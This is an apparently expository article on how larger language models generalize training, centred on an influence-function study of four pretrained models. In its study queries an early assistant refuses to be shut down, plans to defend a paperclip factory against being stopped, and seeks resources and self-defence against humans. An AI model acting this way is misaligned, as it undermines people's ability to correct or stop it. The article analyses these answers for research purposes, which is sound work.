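# Evidence that larger language models generalize fine-tuning through more abstract concepts

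## What would it mean for fine-tuning to generalize through a concept?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers usually build one in at least two stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. According to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, websites and scientific papers. Fine-tuning comes next and is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research center CSET, separates supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model better at predicting one particular kind of data, from reinforcement learning,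 which rewards some of the model's outputs over others. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples also changes how it responds to prompts outside that set, which is called generalization. Several lines of research bear on the claim that in larger models, this change follows the meaning of the training examples more than their wording. Testing the claim requires first agreeing on what behavior would show that the change follows meaning.

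### Weights, size and LoRA

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. The units form layers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that information becomes more abstract as it passes through them. In an image model, for example, the first layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

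A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the weights plus a small number of other adjustable values. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used models ranging from 125 million parameters (a version of RoBERTa) to 175 billion (GPT-3), a factor of 1,400. Larger models also tend to be more capable in general, so a difference between a small and a large model may not come from the parameter count itself.

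Full fine-tuning may change every parameter, which is expensive. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheap alternative that Hu and colleagues proposed. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer then outputs

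h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the added term contributes nothing until training changes B. A square matrix with 12,288 rows in GPT-3 contains about 151 million numbers, while B and A together contain 98,304 when r = 4. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention part of the network, which relates tokens to one another. At r = 4, this reduced the file stored for each fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA more broadly, as adding such a term to each linear layer.

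The formula also shows why the effects of narrow training aren't automatically confined to inputs like the training examples. The layer computes BAx for every input, whether or not x resembles anything in the training set. The size of the term's effect depends on x, which beyond the first layer is an internal representation of the text. An adjustment learned on one passage will tend to act on a differently worded passage if the model represents the two in similar ways, and may do almost nothing if it represents them in unrelated ways. The same holds for full fine-tuning, since one set of weights handles all prompts. A model with more abstract internal representations could therefore plausibly generalize across changes of wording where a model with less abstract ones would not.

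### Why examples never settle the matter

Philosophers knew about the underlying problem long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes Goodman's version. Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. A thing is "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or was not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that the next emerald examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. There are endless other predicates like "grue", and no amount of past evidence can rule them all out.

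Goodman answered that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or predicates that cover the same things, in many more past predictions.

Fine-tuning has the same gap. Training scores the model only on the examples, so two sets of weights that give identical replies to them get identical scores, however much their replies differ on other inputs. Adding examples excludes some of the alternatives but never all of them. Which of the remaining alternatives training produces depends on the training method, the architecture and, above all, the pretrained model. Pretraining thus plays something like the role of Goodman's entrenchment. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply his term "projectability" to alignment training in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They hypothesize that an ethical outlook used in fine-tuning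 will carry over well to distant cases only if pretraining left the model with a robust representation of that outlook.

### Three readings of one trained change

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 English conversations about Python code. In each one, the model has written a faulty program and the user reports that the result looks wrong. The training reply names the bug, states that the model introduced it, and fixes it without a display of remorse. (Anthropic asks for roughly this behavior, ownership of mistakes without self-flagellation, in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have.) "Admitting a mistake" here means producing such a reply, and implies nothing about guilt or belief inside the model.

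A new prompt can resemble these conversations on the surface or more abstractly. A surface match shares words or format, as when another user complains in nearly the same phrases about another Python loop. An abstract match shares theme, structure or meaning, but few words. For instance, a user might write in Finnish that the model's seating plan puts two guests on one chair. This prompt contains no code or English, but as in these conversations, the model made an error in something it produced.

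Suppose the developer finds that the model now admits more mistakes. There are three readings of that change:

- It follows surface matches. The model admits fault when a prompt looks like the training prompts, and hardly ever otherwise.
- It follows a concept, roughly as a person would. The model admits fault where there is an error and the error is its own, whatever the language or subject.
- It spreads widely without respecting the concept's limits. The model takes the blame in Finnish as readily as in English, for its own errors, for the user's errors, and for work that contains none.

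A model may not form abstractions the way people do, which complicates the phrase "roughly as a person would." *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) describes human abstraction as reducing many instances to a few concepts and relationships, which people then apply to new cases. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) holds that people and machines generalize through different processes, which produce categories and rules in people and probability distributions in machines. But a model could still apply a concept to the same cases a person would, even if it gets there by a different process. An outsider can test whether it does by observing its behavior, without first settling what goes on inside.

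### Reach and boundary

Two quantities distinguish the three readings. Reach is how far a trained behavior carries over to new cases where the concept applies, and boundary is how well the behavior stays limited to cases where it applies.

To measure both, the developer writes 200 new conversations that share few words with the training set. The model has made an error in only 100 of them, so admitting fault in any of the other 100 is a wrongful confession. Before fine-tuning, the model admits fault in 10% of the conversations with an error and 2% of those without. The table shows a possible outcome for each of the three readings.

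| Outcome | Admits fault where it erred | Change | Admits fault where it did not err | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface model | 10% → 15% | +5 points | 2% → 2% | 0 points |
| Concept model | 10% → 90% | +80 points | 2% → 7% | +5 points |
| Spread model | 10% → 90% | +80 points | 2% → 77% | +75 points |

A developer needs both the change in cases with an error and the change in wrongful confessions to tell the three models apart. In cases with an error, the concept model and the spread model both show +80. On wrongful confessions alone, the surface model does best, but a model that had learned nothing would tie with it. Subtracting one change from the other gives 75 for the concept model and 5 for each of the other two. That singles out the concept model but makes the surface model, which barely changed, look the same as the spread model, which changed almost everywhere.

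The gap greatly affects how much a user can learn from an admission. Suppose the model's work contains an error in one conversation out of ten. Over 1,000 conversations, the concept model makes 90 true admissions and 63 wrongful ones, so its admissions are right about 59% of the time. The spread model makes the same 90 true admissions but 693 wrongful ones, so its admissions are right about 11% of the time. A user who knew only the error rate would already have guessed 10%, so the spread model's admissions carry almost no information, even though it has become much readier to admit fault. The concept model's increase of 5 points also has a downside, since it raises the number of wrongful admissions in those 1,000 conversations from 18 before training to 63.

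The result also depends on which error-free cases the developer picks. If they were all cheerful exchanges about gardening, even the spread model might pass, since nothing in them would prompt a confession. Good controls differ from the real cases only in the respect being tested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses such controls for training sets, which share prompts, domain and format and differ only in the replies. Test cases can be matched in the same way. For example, the total could be wrong in one conversation because the loop stops an item early, and wrong in the matched conversation because the user's file lacks a row, even though the loop is correct. A third version might contain a real bug in a function that the user's colleague wrote, to test whether the model distinguishes its own errors from other people's.

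Some trained behaviors are of little use unless the model limits them to the right situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to write convincing but wrong medical advice as test material for medical students. The same model should stay truthful when it grades the students' answers.

### Tests for human-like concept use

Reach and boundary are the core of it, but a person's use of a concept has more structure than two averages can show. Four tests would together make a fair case that a model has generalized in a human-like way:

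- The behavior survives rewording and translation. The tester changes the words, the language and the format, and keeps the facts. A steep fall in admissions points to surface matches. The spread model passes this test without difficulty.
- The behavior stops at matched control cases. The spread model fails here. The surface model passes, though only because it has so little behavior to stop.
- The behavior weakens for less typical cases. People treat some cases as better examples of a concept than others. A bug in code that the model has just written is a plain mistake. Recommending a software library that was sound at the time, and that its maintainers dropped a month later, is barely one. Admissions should thin out somewhere between the two. There is a catch, which is that less typical cases usually share fewer words with the training set as well, so a surface model can show the same slope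 unless the tester holds the wording constant.
- The behavior agrees with what people predict. The tester shows people some of the training examples, asks them what the model ought to do in each new case, and compares the answers with what it does. People will disagree on some cases, so it would be unfair to ask for closer agreement with them than they have with one another.

Comparison with people's predictions also exposes a weakness in the example. All 1,000 conversations contain a justified complaint, so the data fit both "own up to your errors" and "agree with a user who complains". A model that learned the second would wrongly confess in most of the matched controls, much like the spread model in the table, but it would still be following a concept that people recognize and that has limits (it would not confess to a satisfied user). So what counts as "spread" depends on the concept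 the developer had in mind. Anthropic worries, for example, that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where that did not serve the person, might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Controls without a complaint would help show which concept a model has learned, and training examples with unjustified complaints would help teach the intended one.

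How fine-tuning generalizes matters for alignment because the training examples cover few of the situations a model will meet, and Del Pinal and colleagues point out that novel situations become more likely the longer a model stays in use. If good behavior depends on surface similarity to the training examples, rephrasing a request can defeat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs this way. If training generalizes too broadly, a model may refuse harmless requests, or a flaw in a narrow set of examples may affect its behavior in unrelated domains. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) and other work call this second effect emergent misalignment.

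## Do larger models draw on training texts that match in meaning rather than wording?

Tests of reach and boundary start from the training examples and look at how a model responds to new prompts. Researchers can also start from a response, identify the training texts that made it more probable, and check whether those texts resemble it mostly on the surface or at a more abstract level. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the company's own research, if a model splices passages together, the most influential texts should contain thoughts nearly identical to those in the response, while texts related only by theme would be a sign of higher-level concepts.

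In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues compared four language models and found that the training texts that most influenced a model's response were more abstractly related to it in larger models. The study covers pretraining, so it is a starting point for the claim about fine-tuning but not direct evidence for it.

### The influence of a single text

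An influence function estimates what one text contributes to a model by approximating how the model would change if it were trained again with an extra copy of that text. Measuring this directly would take a full training run per text. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. Before Grosse and colleagues, nobody had applied them to a model with more than about 300 million parameters.

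The derivation is short. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on a text z, which is low when the model gives high probability to each next token. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize J(θ), the average loss over all N training texts. Now give one text, m, a little extra weight ε. The best weights become those that minimize

J(θ) + ε L(m, θ)

At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of slopes with one entry per weight, equals zero:

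∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(m, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(m, θ*) = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian of J, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves as the weights change. The extra weight on m shifts the model's weights in a way that lowers the loss on m. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and only slightly in directions where it rises steeply.

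The remaining step converts the shift in weights into a change in output. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model assigns to a chosen completion after a chosen prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of m on that completion is

I(m) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*)

A positive value means that more weight on m makes the completion more probable. In Grosse and colleagues' scores, a value of 1 means that adding one copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

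Real networks don't meet the assumptions of this derivation. Many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so H may have no inverse or may curve downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that never curves downward. The damping term λ is a small positive number added to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. The formula they computed is

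I(m) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

where θ now stands for the weights at which training actually stopped.

### An example with two weights

In a hypothetical example, a model has only two weights and two training texts, A and B. The loss on the query (the completion whose probability is being studied) has the gradient (1, 1). Since that loss is −f, the gradient of f is (−1, −1), and the two minus signs in the formula cancel. The curvature is 4 along the first weight and 0.25 along the second, with no damping.

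| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Raw overlap with the query gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Shift in the weights per unit of ε | (−0.5, 0) | (0, −4) |
| Curvature-weighted score | 0.5 | 4 |

A has twice the raw overlap of B, but after accounting for curvature, B scores 4 and A scores 0.5. A acts on a weight where small changes quickly raise the loss on all the other training texts, so the best compromise barely changes it. B acts on a weight that can change a lot without raising that loss much.

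Damping narrows the gap between the two scores. Grosse and colleagues set the damping term λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. In this example, that rule gives λ = 0.2125 and scores of about 0.47 for A and 2.16 for B.

The curvature weighting greatly changes which texts rank highest. On the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 training texts with and without it for the query "Inflation is often measured using", completed by "the Consumer Price Index". With the weighting, 36 of the top 50 texts contained one of the query's key terms. With raw overlap, only 10 did, and the top text was a glossary about airbags and salvage titles for used cars. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later checked several such methods against small models that they had retrained without the relevant texts. Raw overlap was consistently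 the weakest. K-FAC, the simpler method that Grosse and colleagues' EK-FAC refines, was the best at recovering the texts behind four grammatical patterns.

### What EK-FAC makes affordable

The curvature matrix has one row and one column per weight. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would contain about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. LiSSA, the standard method before 2023, approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the query's gradient without storing the matrix. It does this in small steps, often thousands of them, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. It has to repeat the whole process for each new query.

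EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the matrix with something much smaller:

1. It treats the layers as unrelated to one another, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer and zeros everywhere else.
2. It approximates each block by two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Combining them (by an operation called the Kronecker product) gives an approximation to the full block.
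3. It takes the main directions, or eigenvectors, of the two small matrices and measures the curvature along each combined direction from data. This is the eigenvalue correction. Plain K-FAC would just multiply the values from the two small matrices.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its exact block has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about three million numbers. Damping adds λ to each measured curvature, and inverting then amounts to dividing by the results. Researchers fit the approximation once per model and reuse it for every query. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC and LiSSA with a slow, direct calculation of the quantity both methods estimate, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched the direct calculation about as well as LiSSA did, with a fraction of the computation when there were several queries.

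Each score also requires the loss gradient of one training text. Computing these gradients for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to keep only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, using a standard search technique called TF-IDF. This takes little compute, but it favors texts with similar wording and would miss many that match only in meaning. The second, which they used for most of their comparisons, was to scan unfiltered texts for hundreds of queries in a single pass. They compressed each query's side of the formula, with negligible error, so that all the queries would fit in memory.

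### The design of the comparison

The four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The calculation covered only their multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. For each query, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or roughly 5 billion tokens, which is only a fraction of the pretraining data. They had estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million sequences would be enough to find as many highly influential texts as the word-based filter did.

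Each query consists of a prompt and a completion. Many came from conversations with an early AI assistant, which ran on a larger, fine-tuned model. For each query, the influence scores for all four models are based on the same fixed completion, so the small and large models' lists of influential training texts can't differ because the models gave different answers.

### From shared phrases to shared themes

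In the best-known query, the user says that the experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant declines and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the smallest model, all of the top 20 texts share short strings of tokens with this exchange but have little or nothing to do with its content. One is a history of Anglican bishops in the American colonies, another covers an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing", and a third describes stock market colleges that "want to continue existing". For the largest model, the top text is a science fiction passage in which the spaceship computer Hal asks its crew why they can't stay. The second is a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert as a snake watches him. It has no AI or shutdown in it, and its link to the query is the prospect of death.

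Abstract matches are much more common at 52 billion parameters, but the large model's top ten texts still include surface matches and apparent noise. Besides those two examples, the list includes a household AI that refuses to unlock the front door, a script for a chatbot that denies having emotions, and an argument that nobody can force a person to donate bone marrow, all of which fit themes of machine minds or consent. It also includes a geometry lesson told by talking shapes, a polemic about an intelligence report on jihadists, and a story about a car dealer who is out $40,000, none of which has an obvious connection to the query. One of the better matches, in which aliens debate whether to let humanity "continue existing", repeats the phrase that accounted for the small model's list.

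Four other queries show a similar change from the smallest to the largest model:

- **Trade.** The user tells the assistant that its helpfulness and harmlessness modules could trade favors, so that one slightly harmful answer now buys a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant rejects the deal and warns of "a race to the bottom".
- **Parody.** The user claims to have an illness that requires false answers, and asks who leads Canada. The assistant names Justin Bieber, and says he made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup".
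- **Arithmetic.** Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The assistant works out the total, 72, step by step.
- **Binary search.** The prompt is the start of a Python function that finds a number in a sorted list, with the variables renamed to single letters to remove hints. The completion finishes it.

The table gives one text per model for each of these, with its influence score, plus the inflation query for comparison.

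| Query | Text for the 810-million model | Score | Text for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | A comment on parody and misinformation that contains "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | An essay on designing goals for a cleaning robot so that it does no damage | 0.126 |
| Parody | A blog post about remixing a Nickelback song | 2.570 | A spoof of Brexit, with hard borders between villages on a Scottish island | 0.096 |
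| Arithmetic | A legal dispute over clips that hold up an elevator | 0.411 | A worked example about the average number of friends in a group | 0.081 |
| Binary search | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | A binary search in Java, with ordinary variable names | 0.015 |
| Inflation | A textbook passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | An economics question with notes that name the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

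Of the four queries, the parody query gives the most consistent evidence, because the contrast between the models holds across their top 50 texts and not just in a chosen example. All 50 of the small model's texts contain keywords such as "Nickelback". The large model's 50 include satire about British and American politics, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

The arithmetic and code examples need more careful interpretation. For arithmetic, Grosse and colleagues skipped the small model's top five texts, which only repeat stray tokens such as "add", and chose the large model's second text, after a transcript of someone solving trigonometry problems. The chosen text, about friends, matches step-by-step arithmetic well, but it also shares the word "friends" with the query. For binary search, they chose the large model's third text because it was an interesting case. The two ranked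 above it were Python code full of if-else statements and a sorting algorithm in Java. The small model's top 100 texts also contained real code, though it was less closely related to searching a list. So the small model's matches weren't based purely on shared letters, and the difference between the models is one of degree.

Readers can find a theme in almost any pair of texts, which is a concern with all of these examples. As a partial check, Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to summarize the top texts for seven queries and describe how each text related to its query. The crowdworkers, who weren't told about the experiment, found most of the texts relevant.

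The large model's text also has the lower score in every row of the table, and the gap is widest for parody. On the study's scale, one more copy of the Nickelback post would make the small model about 13 times as likely to produce the Bieber answer, while one more copy of the Brexit spoof would raise the large model's probability by about 10%. Scores above 0.1 were rare for the 52-billion-parameter model, and none exceeded 1 in the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A typical answer therefore draws on a great many texts, but some contribute far more than others.

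### Where size makes less difference

The inflation query doesn't follow the pattern, because the small model's text already states the answer. Grosse and colleagues found that, across all four models, the top 100 texts for simple factual queries often contained the fact in question. For the opening of *Anna Karenina* or the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 texts all contained near-identical passages at every model size.

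This is not strong evidence that small models understand facts about inflation. A text that states how economists measure inflation will nearly always contain "inflation" and "Consumer Price Index", so a model that relied on wording and one that relied on meaning would have similar lists of training texts. A query can distinguish these models only when related texts use different words, as with parody or a refusal to shut down.

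*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, each trained on the same range of datasets. Changing the dataset generally affected the two models' predictions in similar ways, although the strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the smaller model. This similarity is a more general reason for caution, but it does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding. The comparison concerns whole datasets and average performance, and two models could respond alike to a better mix of data while relying on different individual texts for a given answer. The larger model was also smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues examined, so the difference may appear only at sizes the comparison did not cover.

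Sindlinger and colleagues found some support for the 2023 trend in models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They looked at reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". With more training text, the most influential sentences included fewer reflexives and more related constructions, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For the other grammatical patterns they tested, the share of exact matches changed only modestly. Their models are tiny by current standards, and they mostly scaled up the amount of text rather than the number of parameters. They also describe the 2023 study as finding that surface features drive influence, which is a fair summary of the results for its smallest model but doesn't fit those for its largest well.

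### The same texts in Korean and Turkish

Translation removes shared words more thoroughly than paraphrase does. Grosse and colleagues used the shutdown query and a simple factual one, "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen." For each model, they found the ten English texts that most influenced each query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and measured how much the same texts influenced the translated versions.

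In the 810-million-parameter model, the English texts had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size and was strongest in the 52-billion-parameter model.

This cross-language result is the study's most convincing evidence of abstraction. An English text and a Korean sentence share almost no tokens, so overlap in wording can hardly explain how one influences the other. The test also doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about themes, because the texts stay fixed and only the language of the query changes. It works even for the water query, which states a plain fact. For facts of this kind, English texts alone could not separate wording from meaning.

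The test is small, with two queries, two languages and ten texts per model. It also doesn't show why the influence grows with model size. Small models may know too little Korean or Turkish to represent the translated queries well, so part of the growth may reflect better knowledge of those languages. Either way, the larger models represent the English and translated versions in a way that lets training on one affect the other. The Finnish seating-plan example would need this kind of transfer, although in this test it occurs within pretraining.

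### Where in the network the abstract matches sit

EK-FAC treats the layers as unrelated, so every influence score is a sum with one term per layer. This let Grosse and colleagues see which part of the network each text acted through. When they averaged the terms for the largest model over the top 500 texts for each of 50 queries, the influence was spread almost evenly from the first layers to the last.

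Individual queries differed considerably from that average. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers, those nearest the output, for memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. Conversations in which the assistant role-played depended mainly on the middle layers, with some influence at both ends. The smallest model had a similar but less consistent pattern, with no clear pattern for arithmetic and code. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its weaker grasp of those subjects.

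They then ranked the texts again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the network, limiting this to the 10,000 texts with the highest overall scores to save computation. One query paired the question "What are your goals?" with an assistant's answer that included becoming superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The top text for the upper third was business advice about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". For the lower third it was speculation about fake video that happened to contain the word "superintelligent". For the middle third it was an essay arguing that a machine with a fixed goal will try to protect its own existence, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off.

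The inflation query showed the same pattern. The top texts for the lower and upper thirds both named the Consumer Price Index. The top text for the middle third listed economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, but did not mention the index.

The most abstract matches therefore come from the middle of the network, while both ends stay close to the wording. Abstraction doesn't simply increase from layer to layer, because a language model has to read particular tokens at one end and predict particular tokens at the other, and both tasks depend on exact words. The inflation example also shows that a more abstract match isn't always more useful. The middle third's top text doesn't explain how economists measure inflation. To complete the sentence correctly, the model needs the specific association as well as the general subject.

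To save computation, many researchers had calculated influence only for the final layer. If abstract matches mostly act through the middle layers, that shortcut could make a large model look much more dependent on wording than it is.

### Imitation or planning

Several of the queries come from conversations in which the early assistant behaved like a misaligned AI. In one, it refused to be shut down. In another, the user asked it to think like a superintelligent agent and plan how to make paperclips, and its plan included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. The third is the answer about becoming superintelligent, which also listed acquiring resources and defending itself against hostile humans.

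Grosse and colleagues considered a range of explanations for such answers. At one extreme, a model might stitch together phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might simulate an agent in detail and work out which actions would serve that agent's goals. In between, it might have learned how certain kinds of characters tend to behave, but not why.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the influential texts for the shutdown query were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being, often with some wish to survive. For the other two queries, nearly all the top texts were articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclip query discussed the thought experiment behind the query, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips does so at humanity's expense. The smallest model's texts were mostly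 unrelated to the queries in meaning. Its text for the paperclip query was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, and its text for the question about goals was from a page about Minecraft servers, which told players to survive and "defend yourself" against others.

From this, Grosse and colleagues concluded that the role-play results from imitation. The large model has learned from stories about such characters and from explicit descriptions of how such systems might behave. But they don't think it copies sentences. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, although their word-based filter was well suited to finding them. The imitation therefore seems to happen at an abstract level, and the man in the desert is the clearest case, since a human's fear of death contributed to an AI's refusal to shut down. (Word order still mattered, however: a text had little influence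 when its key phrases came in the reverse order.)

The case against planning is weaker. If the paperclip answer came from a general ability to plan, one might expect the most influential texts to include some about complicated plans, and Grosse and colleagues saw none. But a model could learn this ability from small contributions by a huge number of texts, none of which would rank high enough for the scan to find. They call their results only weak evidence against planning, and prefer imitation because it is simpler and is enough to explain the answers they examined.

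## How reliable is the influence-function evidence, and does it apply to fine-tuning?

Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining, so their scores identify the texts that made the model able to give an answer before fine-tuning began. They acknowledge that the scores don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that answer rather than another.

Applying the result to fine-tuning therefore takes a further inference. In a large model at the end of pretraining, learning a little more from one text also changes the model's predictions on texts with a similar theme, even if they share few words. Fine-tuning starts from those same weights, so a fine-tuning example should also affect prompts with a similar theme, and this effect should depend less on shared wording in a larger model. This inference is plausible, but it could fail in several ways.

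### Where the inference could fail

An influence score doesn't describe what a single step of fine-tuning does. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, write out the effect of one plain gradient step on a training text t. If η is the size of the step, the loss on another text p changes by about

−η ∇L(t)ᵀ ∇L(p)

This is the raw overlap between the two gradients, without the curvature weighting used in an influence score. That weighting represents the rest of the pretraining corpus, on which the model has to keep doing well, and it is missing here because fine-tuning usually leaves that corpus out. In the 810-million-parameter model, raw overlap gave far worse matches than the weighted score, so a text with a high influence score wouldn't necessarily have much effect in a fine-tuning set. Optimizers such as Adam probably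 narrow this difference, since they take smaller steps on weights whose gradients are usually large.

Longer fine-tuning adds another problem, because many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the optimizer's built-in tendencies, shaped by what the model learned in pretraining, and Grosse and colleagues note that current influence methods don't model this.

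Fine-tuning data is also more uniform than pretraining data. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations about faulty Python programs, every conversation is in English and contains code. Any feature they all share pushes the weights in the same direction 1,000 times, whether it is part of the concept or incidental to the format. Pretraining texts about a theme such as survival vary much more in wording, so what they have in common is more likely to be the theme. Narrow fine-tuning could therefore teach surface features even to a model whose pretraining influences are quite abstract.

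### What the scores leave out

Even for pretraining, an influence score comes closer to estimating the proximal Bregman response function than to estimating what would happen if a developer added a text and retrained the model from scratch. This function describes how the model's weights would shift from where training stopped if the loss on one chosen text counted for more. The new weights are the best compromise between lowering that loss and avoiding two penalties, one for changing the model's outputs on the other training texts and one for moving the weights far.

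Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against this function and found a good match, but did not test how well the function captures training. Because the function is local to the final weights, they expect it to miss large reorganizations, such as when a new circuit forms through simultaneous changes to several weight matrices. If a large model acquires a concept that way, the influence scores won't identify the texts that triggered the change. The scores can still show that the finished model treats two texts as related, which matters most for the inference to fine-tuning.

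Grosse and colleagues measured influence only for weights in multilayer perceptron layers, which also makes their evidence harder to apply to fine-tuning. A developer who follows Hu and colleagues' original LoRA recipe changes only the attention weights and leaves the multilayer perceptron layers as they were.

The scan was partial, so it may have missed the most influential texts. For most queries, the highest scores follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. The curve that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the scores for the shutdown query has an infinite standard deviation, so a larger scan could well find texts with much higher scores. But this limitation applies to the small models too, and it doesn't obviously favor abstract matches in the large one.

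A filter on the results is more of a concern. Grosse and colleagues noticed that texts often looked irrelevant when almost all of their influence came from a few tokens. For each text they took the list of influence values for its tokens and divided the root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values. They marked the text as spurious if the result was above 2/3. When k tokens share the influence equally and the rest have none, this ratio is 1/√k:

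| Tokens that share the influence | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Removed |
| 2 | 0.71 | Removed |
| 3 | 0.58 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.32 | Kept |

The filter thus removes matches that depend on one or two tokens, which are among the most superficial. Grosse and colleagues don't know whether these matches are errors of the method or real influences. If they are real, filtering them out makes the large model's lists look more abstract than they should. But the small model's lists are full of surface matches even after filtering, so the filter probably didn't create the whole contrast between the models.

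Finally, Grosse and colleagues judged abstraction by reading the texts. The crowdworkers' summaries check relevance, but a text can be relevant because of its wording. Without a numerical score for abstraction, we can't tell how much more abstract a model's generalization becomes between 6.4 and 52 billion parameters, or whether the increase is similar for most queries.

### Reversed phrases

One of the study's results limits how human-like the abstraction can be. For the query "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much each text would influence a query about it.

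Rewordings kept a high influence score as long as they preserved the meaning and put the name, Zorald Pfaff, last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply. Deleting the office he held from the reversed sentence made no difference to the score, so the little influence that remained came from the string "Zorald Pfaff", and the fact about him had close to zero influence.

Translation showed the same effect. For an English passage followed by its Mandarin version, the most influential training texts also mostly had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the languages cut the influence scores by a factor of ten or more. One printed example fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin half alone scored 0.020. The trend was consistent across model sizes.

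They suggest this happens because a model's lower layers process the tokens it has already read, while its upper layers predict the next one. Training on a sentence that opens with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers process the name, but answering the query requires the upper layers to produce it. Since the layers don't share weights, a change to the lower layers doesn't update the upper ones.

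Larger models generalize more abstractly, but not in every way a person would expect. Someone who knows that Pfaff was Astrobia's first president can answer both "Who was Astrobia's first president?" and "Who was Pfaff?" A 52-billion-parameter model may connect a man dying in the desert with an AI facing shutdown, yet gain almost nothing from a sentence stating the right fact in the wrong order. Influence scores are local estimates, so full training might overcome the effect of order, but experiments that train models on such facts have found a similar asymmetry, known as the reversal curse.

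### Later studies of pretraining data

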